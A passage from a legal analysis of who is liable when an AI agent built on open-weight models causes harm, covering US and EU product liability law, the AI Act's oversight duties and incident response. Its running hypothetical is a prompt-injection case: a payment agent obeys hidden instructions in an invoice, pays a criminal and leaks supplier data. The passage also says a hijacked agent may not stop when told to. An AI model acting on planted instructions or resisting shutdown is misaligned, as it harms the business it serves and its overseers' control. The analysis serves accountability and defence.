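Before a developer could be liable as the maker of a component, a court would have to accept that free weights are a product and that the developer distributed them commercially. The Restatement mainly covers physical goods, but extends to other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. It also covers businesses that give products away to promote some other commercial activity. A company that releases free weights to steer customers towards a paid service fits that description well, but a student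 sharing an experiment does not.

### Warning about what other people add

Patrick O'Neil served on the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany from 1965 to 1967, supervising equipment repairs in its engine and boiler rooms. The work released asbestos dust. Nearly forty years later he developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, and after his death his family sued the companies that had made the ship's valves and pumps. Those companies had supplied some parts containing asbestos, but the Navy had replaced that asbestos long before O'Neil came aboard, and other companies had made the asbestos he breathed.

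In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the Supreme Court of California rejected the family's argument that the makers should have warned about harm they could have foreseen. It held that foreseeing the harm is not enough to make a manufacturer liable for another company's product. The manufacturer's own product must have contributed substantially to the harm, or the manufacturer must have taken a substantial part in creating the harmful combination.

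The court thought a wider duty would make companies study every product that customers might use with their own, and would give customers so many warnings that they would stop reading them. The pump makers had no influence over the Navy's choice of insulation and earned nothing from its sale.

On this reasoning, a model's developer has no duty to warn about a badly designed payment system. But O'Neil doesn't protect the developer from a claim about the model itself. In that case, the Supreme Court of California distinguished an earlier case about power tools used to grind metal. The toxic dust came from the metal and from other companies' grinding discs, but the tools' own action released it. A language model that turns a sentence in an invoice into a request to change a bank account is more like those tools than the valves in O'Neil, because the model's own action produces the harmful request.

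Seven years later, the US Supreme Court took a broader view of the duty to warn in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Two Navy veterans had developed cancer after working near pumps, turbines and other equipment. The manufacturers had delivered much of this equipment without the asbestos it needed to work as intended, and the Navy had added the asbestos itself.

The court held by six votes to three that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a further part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe users will realise the danger. Like the Californian judges, the majority rejected a duty based on foreseeability alone. It also rejected the manufacturers' argument that they had no duty to warn about anything they had not supplied.

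A model needs a harness and tools to work as an agent, and an agent that handles a company's correspondence has to read text from outsiders. A developer that advertises its model for this work has good reason to know that such text can contain hidden instructions, so the DeVries test would support a duty to warn about them. The test would not support a duty to warn against letting one agent both edit bank details and send payments, because the model works without those permissions.

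DeVries has limited authority, however, because the court decided it under maritime law, which has a tradition of special concern for sailors, and expressly declined to set a rule for cases on land. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. He argued that whoever makes a dangerous product can warn about it most cheaply, and will have less reason to do so if others share the cost. That argument suggests the developer should be responsible for warning about hidden instructions, because the weakness is in its own product.

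### Relying on the buyer to know

A developer might answer that companies already know language models can be fooled. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of California set out when a supplier can rely on what its buyer knows.

In the 1970s, Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Some cement pipe contained traces of it. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled the pipe for about ten years without any warning and was diagnosed with mesothelioma in 2011. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. The trial judge cleared Special Electric because Johns-Manville was an expert, but the higher courts disagreed.

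The Supreme Court of California adopted a two-part defence for suppliers. First, the supplier must have warned its immediate buyer, or known that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. Second, it must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn people further down the supply chain. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on a warning, and whether the supplier could have warned those people directly.

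Special Electric's defence failed on both parts. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos in general, but the trial evidence did not show that it knew crocidolite was more dangerous than other types, and one of Special Electric's salesmen had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

A company may similarly know that prompt injection exists without knowing that one model obeys hidden instructions ten times as often as another. If Johns-Manville's general knowledge was not enough, the wholesaler's would probably not be enough either. A developer that lets anyone download its weights would also struggle to show that it relied on a particular buyer's expertise, since it does not know who the buyers are. It would have a much stronger defense if it had disclosed the danger on the model card.

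Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye wanted a stricter rule that would require a supplier either to warn its buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger. She argued that warning a direct buyer is very little burden, and that information technology may now let suppliers find out who else is at risk. Both points apply easily to a company that offers its product as a download.

A developer could try a related defence that protects suppliers of raw materials. In an earlier case that Webb describes, women sued a company that had supplied silicone for breast implants. The company owed them no duty because the silicone was not inherently dangerous, it sold the material in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer substantially changed the material, and the company had little role in the implants. A bank that employs fifty machine learning engineers and retrains a model extensively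 looks rather like that buyer, but a wholesaler whose IT staff followed a fine-tuning tutorial does not.

### Flaws found after release

Developers often learn about a weakness only after thousands of companies have downloaded the weights. Section 10 of the Restatement provides for a duty to warn after sale, though not every state accepts one. It applies when a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

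- The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they do not know about the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The second condition would give a developer of open weights its best excuse, which is that it has no list of users. A claimant could reply that posting a notice on the download page takes a few minutes. If the developer lets users leave an email address, the excuse becomes much weaker with regard to those who do. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against collecting addresses, although collecting them would make users safer.

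The duty would cover the developer's own weights. If Z.AI discovered that a particular phrasing hijacked GLM-5.3, it might have to announce this. It would not have to track every harness and payment system that people connect to the model. Under the Restatement, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless a government order requires it, but a seller that starts a recall can be liable for carrying it out carelessly.

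### The claim against Google

The closest American case about an AI model as a component involved a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and also Google, where the app maker's founders had worked on language models.

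In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim against Google as a component maker continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At that stage, a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and intellectual property to the app, and had supplied cloud computing without which the app could not have existed. The court accepted that this could amount to substantial participation, and that the model's human-like manner could be the defect.

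The court added a limit that developers of open weights will welcome. Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. The court cited a case in which generic drug makers copied another company's label, which did not make that company their supplier.

This helps a developer that publishes a research paper, which someone else then uses to train a model. It helps much less when the developer publishes weights. The wholesaler ran the files that the developer had trained, rather than building a similar model itself, and those files processed the invoice.

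The developer is in a better position on the question of participation. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited a case in which a company had worked with a carmaker on the design of its seats, and even that did not count as substantial participation. Publishing sample code that anyone can use would be a much weaker link. A cloud host that adapts its service to one customer is at greater risk of liability. Garcia also accused Google of aiding the app's maker, and the court let that claim continue partly because Google's services met Character Technologies' specific needs.

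Character Technologies had also argued that its app was not a product. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), the court reasoned that the app's alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. That reasoning would help someone who complains about how an agent works.

No jury considered the evidence. On 8 January 2026, Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. The May 2025 order shows that a claim against the maker of an underlying model can survive an early challenge, but it does not show that such a claim can win.

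A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer and the wholesaler could not use that defence, but they could still blame each other. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. It would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, and would make a company that substantially modifies a system liable as a developer.

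Others think strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, would do more harm than good. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted in JURIST, argues that it would discourage the development of AI systems whose benefits are large but less visible than their harm. This concern has some merit for open weights, because a developer earns nothing from most downloads. It is a weaker objection to a duty to warn, which a developer can meet by publishing what it knows.

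In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described agents as tools and resisted the idea that they "break loose" with wills of their own. According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), Ferguson claimed that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrollable systems carrying out instructions from people. Hennis infers that whoever gave the instruction is liable. In the wholesaler's case, though, a criminal gave the instruction, so the inference doesn't settle which of the two companies should have prevented the agent from obeying it.

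### The new European directive

EU Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies through member states' national laws to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. Under the new rules, software is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove that the maker was negligent.

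A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts take into account its instructions, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the component made the product defective. A component can be intangible, so it can be software. Like most program files, model weights are only numbers that do nothing until someone loads them, so that seems a weak reason to treat a model differently from other software.

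The wholesaler is not exempt from liability just because it never sold its agent. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. Hennis points out that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer.

Fine-tuning on past invoices may or may not be a substantial modification. Where no other product safety rule sets the threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. A developer that encourages fine-tuning and tests its effects has foreseen at least some of them. It might therefore be easier for a developer that never considered fine-tuning to argue that the wholesaler has become the manufacturer, even though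 it did less to assess the risks.

The two companies could also fall under different rules because of timing. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, eight days before the new rules start. If the wholesaler builds an agent on it in January, the new directive would cover the agent, while Amazon could argue that the older rules apply to the model. It is unclear whether each later download counts as placing the model on the market again. Releasing a new version would more clearly count.

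After release, a maker that still controls a product can be liable for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Being able to supply those updates counts as control. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version but cannot install it, so the developer could sensibly be responsible for offering the fix and the wholesaler for applying it.

### Whether a free release is commercial

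The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". A commercial developer that releases weights for free would qualify only if the weights count as free and open-source software and it develops or supplies them outside commercial activity.

An open-weight model may not count as free and open-source software. The directive's preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code that people can freely use, change and redistribute. Most developers release weights without the training data, and some restrict who can use them. A licence that excludes companies above a certain revenue, as Mistral's modified MIT licence does, is hard to call free in this sense. The case is stronger for a model under the ordinary Apache licence, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a model's source code.

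The commercial half is harder for developers. The directive's definitions expressly include commercial supply that is free of charge. Mistral and Amazon both sell services around the weights they give away, so their releases look like part of a business.

Developers can reply that, under the preamble, putting open-source software on a public repository is not in itself commercial. The preamble lists payment and the use of personal data as examples of what would make it commercial. A company that publishes weights without collecting either could argue that its other business is irrelevant. That argument is plausible, but it would exempt a company that gives away a model to win customers for its hosting service. The better reading is that such a release is commercial, though the question will remain unsettled until the EU's Court of Justice decides it.

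Even if the exclusion applied, the injured person might still be compensated, because a business that builds free software into its own commercial product can be liable for defects in that software. For an in-house agent, that business would be the wholesaler.

### Who could recover what

The invoice fraud caused no physical injury, so suppose the wholesaler also uses an agent to schedule driverless forklifts. The agent receives a message that an aisle will be clear at three o'clock but marks it as clear at two, and a forklift breaks a visiting delivery driver's leg.

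| Loss | Claim against the developer in the US | Claim against the developer under the EU directive | Who else could pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler's 180,000 euros | Very unlikely to succeed | None | The criminal, an insurer or possibly a bank |
| The suppliers' leaked data | Doubtful | None | The wholesaler |
| The driver's broken leg | Possible, with proof of a defect | Possible, with proof of a defect | The wholesaler |

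In the US, the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to the wholesaler's claim for its money. The rule generally bars claims for negligence or a defective product when the claimant has suffered only financial loss, with no injury or damage to other property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove away thousands of residents, the Supreme Court of California decided in 2019 that local businesses could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. A court would probably treat a payment to the wrong account as financial loss too, though the wholesaler might argue that its money was property.

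The rule leaves such losses to contracts, and the wholesaler's only contract with the developer is a licence that provides the model "as is". American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. The wholesaler would have a better chance of recovering its losses if the developer had lied, for instance by publishing a false test result, but calling a model "best-in-class" is too vague to support such a claim.

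The EU directive would not help the wholesaler, because only natural persons can claim and financial loss alone does not count as damage. The wholesaler could still try national contract or tort law, which sometimes limits disclaimers. In Germany, for example, nobody can exclude liability in advance for their own deliberate wrongdoing, but leaving a weakness off a model card is very different from deliberately causing a loss. The wholesaler would probably still owe its real supplier for the goods, since paying a criminal does not normally settle the invoice.

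The suppliers never accepted the developer's licence, so its disclaimer does not ordinarily bind them, but they would still need a valid claim. In the US, a supplier that spent money dealing with the leak would also face the economic loss rule, which courts have applied unevenly to stolen data. The EU directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally, but a leak leaves the original data intact.

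The suppliers would more naturally sue the wholesaler, which may have promised them confidentiality. Individuals whose personal data leaked could also claim compensation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, from a company that unlawfully used their data or decided how it would be used. The developer did neither, since it never received the data. If a supplier did win against the developer, an indemnity clause like the one in Mistral's Research License could require the company that used the model to reimburse the developer.

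The driver has by far the best claim against the developer. A broken leg is personal injury, so the economic loss rule does not apply. Under the Restatement, a disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid product claim for harm to a person. The EU directive is even clearer, because no contract term can limit a maker's liability to the injured person. The driver could sue the wholesaler, the developer or both. If both are liable under the directive, the driver could collect the full amount from either.

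### Proving that a fine-tuned model was defective

The driver would still have to prove that the model was defective, and one mistake does not prove this, because every language model sometimes misreads messages. Under the Restatement, a claim about design normally requires a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. If every competing model makes the same mistake, the developer will say that nobody could have done better. The driver's expert could point to the opening phrases that Hahm and colleagues tested, but those phrases made agents refuse harmful requests. That result would not show that a similar method prevents a model from misreading the time.

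Fine-tuning makes the proof harder, because the developer can say that the wholesaler introduced the fault. An expert could test this by giving the original and fine-tuned versions the same 1,000 similar messages. Suppose the original misreads 20 and the fine-tuned version misreads those 20 plus another 30. Only 20 of the 50 mistakes, or 40%, would then come from the original. US civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so on these figures alone the driver would fail to link the injury to the original model. If 30 of the 50 mistakes came from the original, the figures would favour the driver.

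Testing with the exact message that caused the accident would be better evidence, if somebody kept it. The expert would also need the same harness, settings and version of the weights. If the wholesaler has replaced the model and deleted its logs, it may be impossible to reproduce the failure.

The EU directive makes this somewhat easier. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules help claimants who cannot afford to examine billions of parameters. But a court cannot order the wholesaler to disclose logs it never kept, and the developer can try to rebut any presumption.

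In Europe, the developer could also defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the weights, or that the fault lay in the design of the wholesaler's system. A strong example of such a design fault is a forklift that relies on a language model to determine whether an aisle is clear, with no sensor to check. The wholesaler would have trouble arguing that its fine-tuning left the faulty part of the model untouched, since training can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody can trace to a separate part.

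The driver would therefore probably sue the wholesaler, which runs the forklifts, has insurance and is easy to find. If the wholesaler paid, it could try to recover a share from the developer. The EU directive's ban on disclaimers protects the driver but not the wholesaler, so the "as is" clause might still block the wholesaler's claim.

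## What oversight the law requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act tells companies what to do before and while they use an AI system, whereas liability law decides who pays after an agent has injured someone. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed many of its rules.

### How one company gets two roles

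The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent will typically count as an AI system and contain a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many systems.

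A company's duties depend mainly on whether it is a provider or a deployer. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines both terms. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use".

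A developer such as Z.AI is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model. The wholesaler is the provider of its payment agent, because it built the agent and put it into service for its own use. It is also the deployer, because it uses the agent in its business. If it had bought a finished agent, it would have been only the deployer, and the supplier would have been the provider.

A court would probably reject a company's argument that it is not a provider because its internal tool carries nobody's name or trademark. That reading would let companies escape a provider's duties by building a risky system instead of buying one, and it would leave the words "own use" with little purpose.

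The Act places few duties on intermediaries. Its definitions of importer and distributor cover firms that handle complete AI systems, so a platform that only offers weights for download doesn't seem to be either. The Act gives insurers and security firms no role of their own.

### Why a recruitment agent has duties and a payment agent doesn't

Apart from banning a few practices, the Act regulates high-risk systems most strictly. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice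 and democracy.

Paying suppliers is not one of these uses, so the wholesaler's payment agent is probably not high-risk. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and an agent doesn't become high-risk just because it can lose a company a lot of money. The Commission puts all systems without special risks in a "minimal to no risk" category, which it estimated would include 85% of AI systems when it was preparing the Act.

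Whether the payment agent is high-risk also depends on how the wholesaler describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider determines a system's intended purpose through its instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The wholesaler would be wise to describe its agent as a tool for processing supplier invoices, not as an assistant for any office task, and would have to keep to that description. If someone in human resources connected the agent to the inbox for job applications, the system would probably become high-risk, even if the software were unchanged.

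Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Having a person make the final choice may not change this, because a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, according to Angene (2026) in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't change it either. Agents that feed information to a decision-making system count as one system with it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). An agent that only summarises CVs for a second agent to rank would therefore be part of a high-risk system.

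These draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But their treatment of combined systems makes sense, since otherwise a company could avoid the rules by splitting its software into small enough pieces.

The agent that schedules driverless forklifts is harder to classify. Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and this agent's purpose is to keep the warehouse running efficiently. But the definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers health and safety, and a wrong time in the agent's schedule led to a driver's broken leg.

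Even if the forklift agent were high-risk, most of the Act's oversight rules might not apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in that part, and they do not include the duties on human oversight and logs. The wholesaler would have to look to the machinery rules instead.

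### What the recruitment agent would require

Suppose the wholesaler fine-tunes an open-weight model to sort job applications and runs it as an agent on its own machines. As the provider, it must design the agent so that people can oversee it. Under *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the agent's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is the problem with approval steps that people click through.

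*Article 26* requires the wholesaler, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. A human resources assistant who cannot tell when the agent is malfunctioning would not meet this requirement, nor would an engineer without the authority to switch it off.

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16, which lists a provider's other duties, and Article 72 covers monitoring after a system goes into use. Together, the four articles give the wholesaler these tasks:

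| Task | As provider | As deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Build in controls, or specify controls for the deployer to apply | Appoint competent people who have authority over the agent |
| Logs | Keep the automatic logs it controls | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collect and review experience from use, and correct faults | Watch the agent in operation, and suspend it if it presents a risk |
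| Documentation | Keep technical documents, assess conformity, sign a declaration and register the system | Follow the instructions for use |
| Telling people | Supply instructions for use | Inform workers' representatives, affected workers and job applicants |

Deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control". The wholesaler controls everything its own machines record, but it may not control a host's records, so it has to keep more logs if it runs the model in-house.

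The Commission says that the Act doesn't require any particular internal governance, but a provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. For a recruitment agent, the wholesaler would therefore have to record who is responsible for what, which is close to what the Cloud Security Alliance recommends.

The Act works less well when one company has both roles. Normally a supplier writes the instructions, and the customer follows them and reports problems back. Each may notice the other's mistakes. At the wholesaler, the same three people in IT might write the instructions, follow them and receive their own problem reports. For recruitment systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The wholesaler could meet every formal requirement even if nobody who understands language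 models had examined the agent.

The wholesaler has 600 employees, so it could qualify for several small-business concessions that the Omnibus extends to "small mid-cap" companies. These companies have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most 150 million euros or a balance sheet of at most 129 million. According to Orrick, the concessions include simpler technical documentation, more proportionate expectations for quality management and lower caps on penalties. The wholesaler would still need competent people to oversee the agent.

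### When the duties start

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment agents, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the others. A large company's lawyers can help it interpret a phrase such as "effectively overseen", but the wholesaler would benefit from a standard that explained what to test and record.

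Orrick adds that the rules will cover a stand-alone system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The Act's earlier transitional rule suggests that the same applies to systems that companies built for themselves. If so, a recruitment agent that the wholesaler starts using in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years.

The exemption gives the wholesaler a reason to keep running the old model with its known weaknesses. Replacing it with a safer version might count as a substantial modification, and the wholesaler would then have to meet all the requirements. The Commission could reduce this problem by making clear that security fixes don't end the exemption.

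Some lighter duties already apply, including to the payment agent. The Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since the Omnibus they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it. A short course for the accounts department on hidden instructions would be a sensible start. Companies also have to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the EU did not delay this rule. It could apply if the agent exchanges emails with suppliers. Neither duty requires the wholesaler to monitor the agent or keep its logs.

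### What the model's developer owes

The rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *Article 53* requires these providers to:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
- give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
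- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption removes the duty that would help the wholesaler most. The published weights are a poor substitute because they don't show how often the model obeys a hidden instruction.

The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Mistral's modified MIT licence probably doesn't qualify because it has a revenue limit. If it doesn't, Mistral has to give builders information about the model's limitations, while a developer that uses the Apache licence does not, so the wholesaler might learn more about a model with a more restrictive licence.

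Developers also lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and cause serious harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Prighter's *AI Act obligations for general purpose AI models*, Article 55 also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against cyberattacks.

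These developers may follow a code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers who follow the code must assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is much more specific than anything the Act requires for the wholesaler's payment agent.

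The extra duties do little to help the wholesaler, however. The Commission says it may consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk, so developers may test how their largest models behave as agents. But those tests are meant to prevent large-scale harm, not fraud in a payment queue. The wholesaler will also probably run a small model, whose developer may not have to give the wholesaler any documentation.

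### Getting information from suppliers

The fourth paragraph of *Article 25* gives the provider of a high-risk system another way to get information. It requires a written agreement between the provider and whoever supplies it with a model, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This covers the developer of the recruitment agent's model, and could also cover a cloud host or the supplier of the harness.

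Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from its requirement for a written agreement, but it doesn't exempt suppliers of general-purpose AI models. The developer of a small open-source model therefore needs a written agreement with the wholesaler about what to provide, even though Article 53 doesn't require it to give the wholesaler any documentation.

Article 25 can be read as allowing a developer to publish standard terms with the weights, setting out what information and support it offers. This is more practical than the literal reading, which would require Alibaba to negotiate with every European company that builds a recruitment agent on Qwen. The Act already allows the Commission's AI Office to draft voluntary template terms. An "as is" licence alone would probably not be enough, because it doesn't say what information the company will get.

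The Commission said in its May 2026 draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Those guidelines could settle whether standard terms are enough.

Article 25 also requires the original provider of an ordinary AI system to cooperate with anyone who turns it into a high-risk one. Since the Omnibus, this expressly includes telling them about "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant, and giving them access for testing. This would help a company that adapted a supplier's finished office agent to sort job applications. But the rule covers systems, so it would not help the wholesaler, which downloaded only a model.

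The original provider can also avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably add this statement to their terms. Amazon's similar statement about Ergo makes no difference here, because Ergo is a model, not a system.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model don't automatically take on a provider's duties under Article 53, so the wholesaler doesn't necessarily become the provider of a new model by fine-tuning one.

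Under the indicative test in the Commission's guidelines, described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company becomes the provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses as the threshold a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

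Suppose the wholesaler's model has 8 billion parameters, and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. That gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the original model, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The wholesaler fine-tunes the model on 20,000 past invoices of 2,000 tokens each, making three passes through them. This takes 120 million tokens, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is more than 40,000 times higher, so the wholesaler would need over 800 million invoices to reach it this way. With the default figure for an unknown model, the fine-tuning would still be almost 6,000 times below the threshold.

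Practically no ordinary company will use enough computing power in fine-tuning to become a model provider. This is reasonable, since few could do the paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. Hahm and colleagues' experiments suggest that a company can make a model less cautious by fine-tuning it on harmless data, using far less computing power than the threshold.

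If the wholesaler did cross it, the company might still avoid a model provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds its model into its own system does not place the model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. An agent that sorts job applications would not qualify, because it affects applicants' rights. The payment agent might qualify, but it handles personal data, which could affect people's rights, and paying suppliers could count as essential to providing the wholesaler's products.

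This gap matters less for the recruitment agent, because the wholesaler is the provider of the whole system and has to make sure it meets the Act's requirements, which includes addressing any weakness that fine-tuning introduced. For the payment agent, nobody has to test the fine-tuned version.

### What some American states require

Several American state laws also focus on hiring or on the largest developers. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and requires them to disclose when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. California employment regulations from October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the EU's minimum of six months for logs.

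California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A wholesaler that downloads such a model and fine-tunes it on invoices does not become a developer under the law. None of these three measures would require an American wholesaler to monitor a payment agent.

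### The agents that no oversight duty reaches

Under the AI Act, a company has no specific duty to oversee an in-house agent unless the agent is high-risk. For other agents, the company does not have to appoint anyone to supervise them, keep their logs, test them after fine-tuning or be able to switch them off. These include agents that pay invoices, edit supplier records, answer customers' emails, order stock or write software, provided that they stay out of the high-risk areas the Act lists. Access to a company's entire bank balance does not by itself make an agent high-risk. Companies also have no such duties for recruitment agents until 2 December 2027.

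For agents outside the high-risk category, the Act also does not require the model's developer to monitor them or hosts and security firms to step in, so the company is responsible only by default.

More general laws still apply. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk. An agent that can email suppliers' personal data to anyone would be hard to defend under that rule, so the wholesaler would have good reason to restrict the recipients and log what the agent sends. But the GDPR does not protect the company's money, so it would not require anyone to check the 180,000-euro payment.

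## Who must report and respond when the agent causes harm

Once the payment agent has sent 180,000 euros and a file of personal data to a criminal, someone has to stop it, find out what happened, report it and fix the cause, even though the AI Act does not require anyone to monitor the agent. Because the weights are in-house, the wholesaler has to do nearly all of this work, and some of it has legal deadlines.

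### Noticing the fraud and stopping the agent

Suppose the agent pays the criminal on a Thursday. Nothing looks wrong to the wholesaler, because the agent used its ordinary permissions and the invoice shows as paid. The following Tuesday, the real supplier phones to ask why it hasn't been paid.

People often notice what monitoring software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper also notes that no single organisation can see every sign of an incident. Here the supplier knows that its money is missing, the bank knows where the money went, and the wholesaler has the agent's logs, while the developer knows nothing about the incident.

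Only the wholesaler can switch the agent off. Its IT staff should remove the agent's access to the inbox, the supplier records and the payment queue, because a model that has just followed a criminal's instructions may not stop when told to. Finance should cancel any suspicious payments still in the queue and ask the bank to recall the 180,000 euros. After five days most of the money is probably gone, though the receiving bank may be able to freeze what is left.

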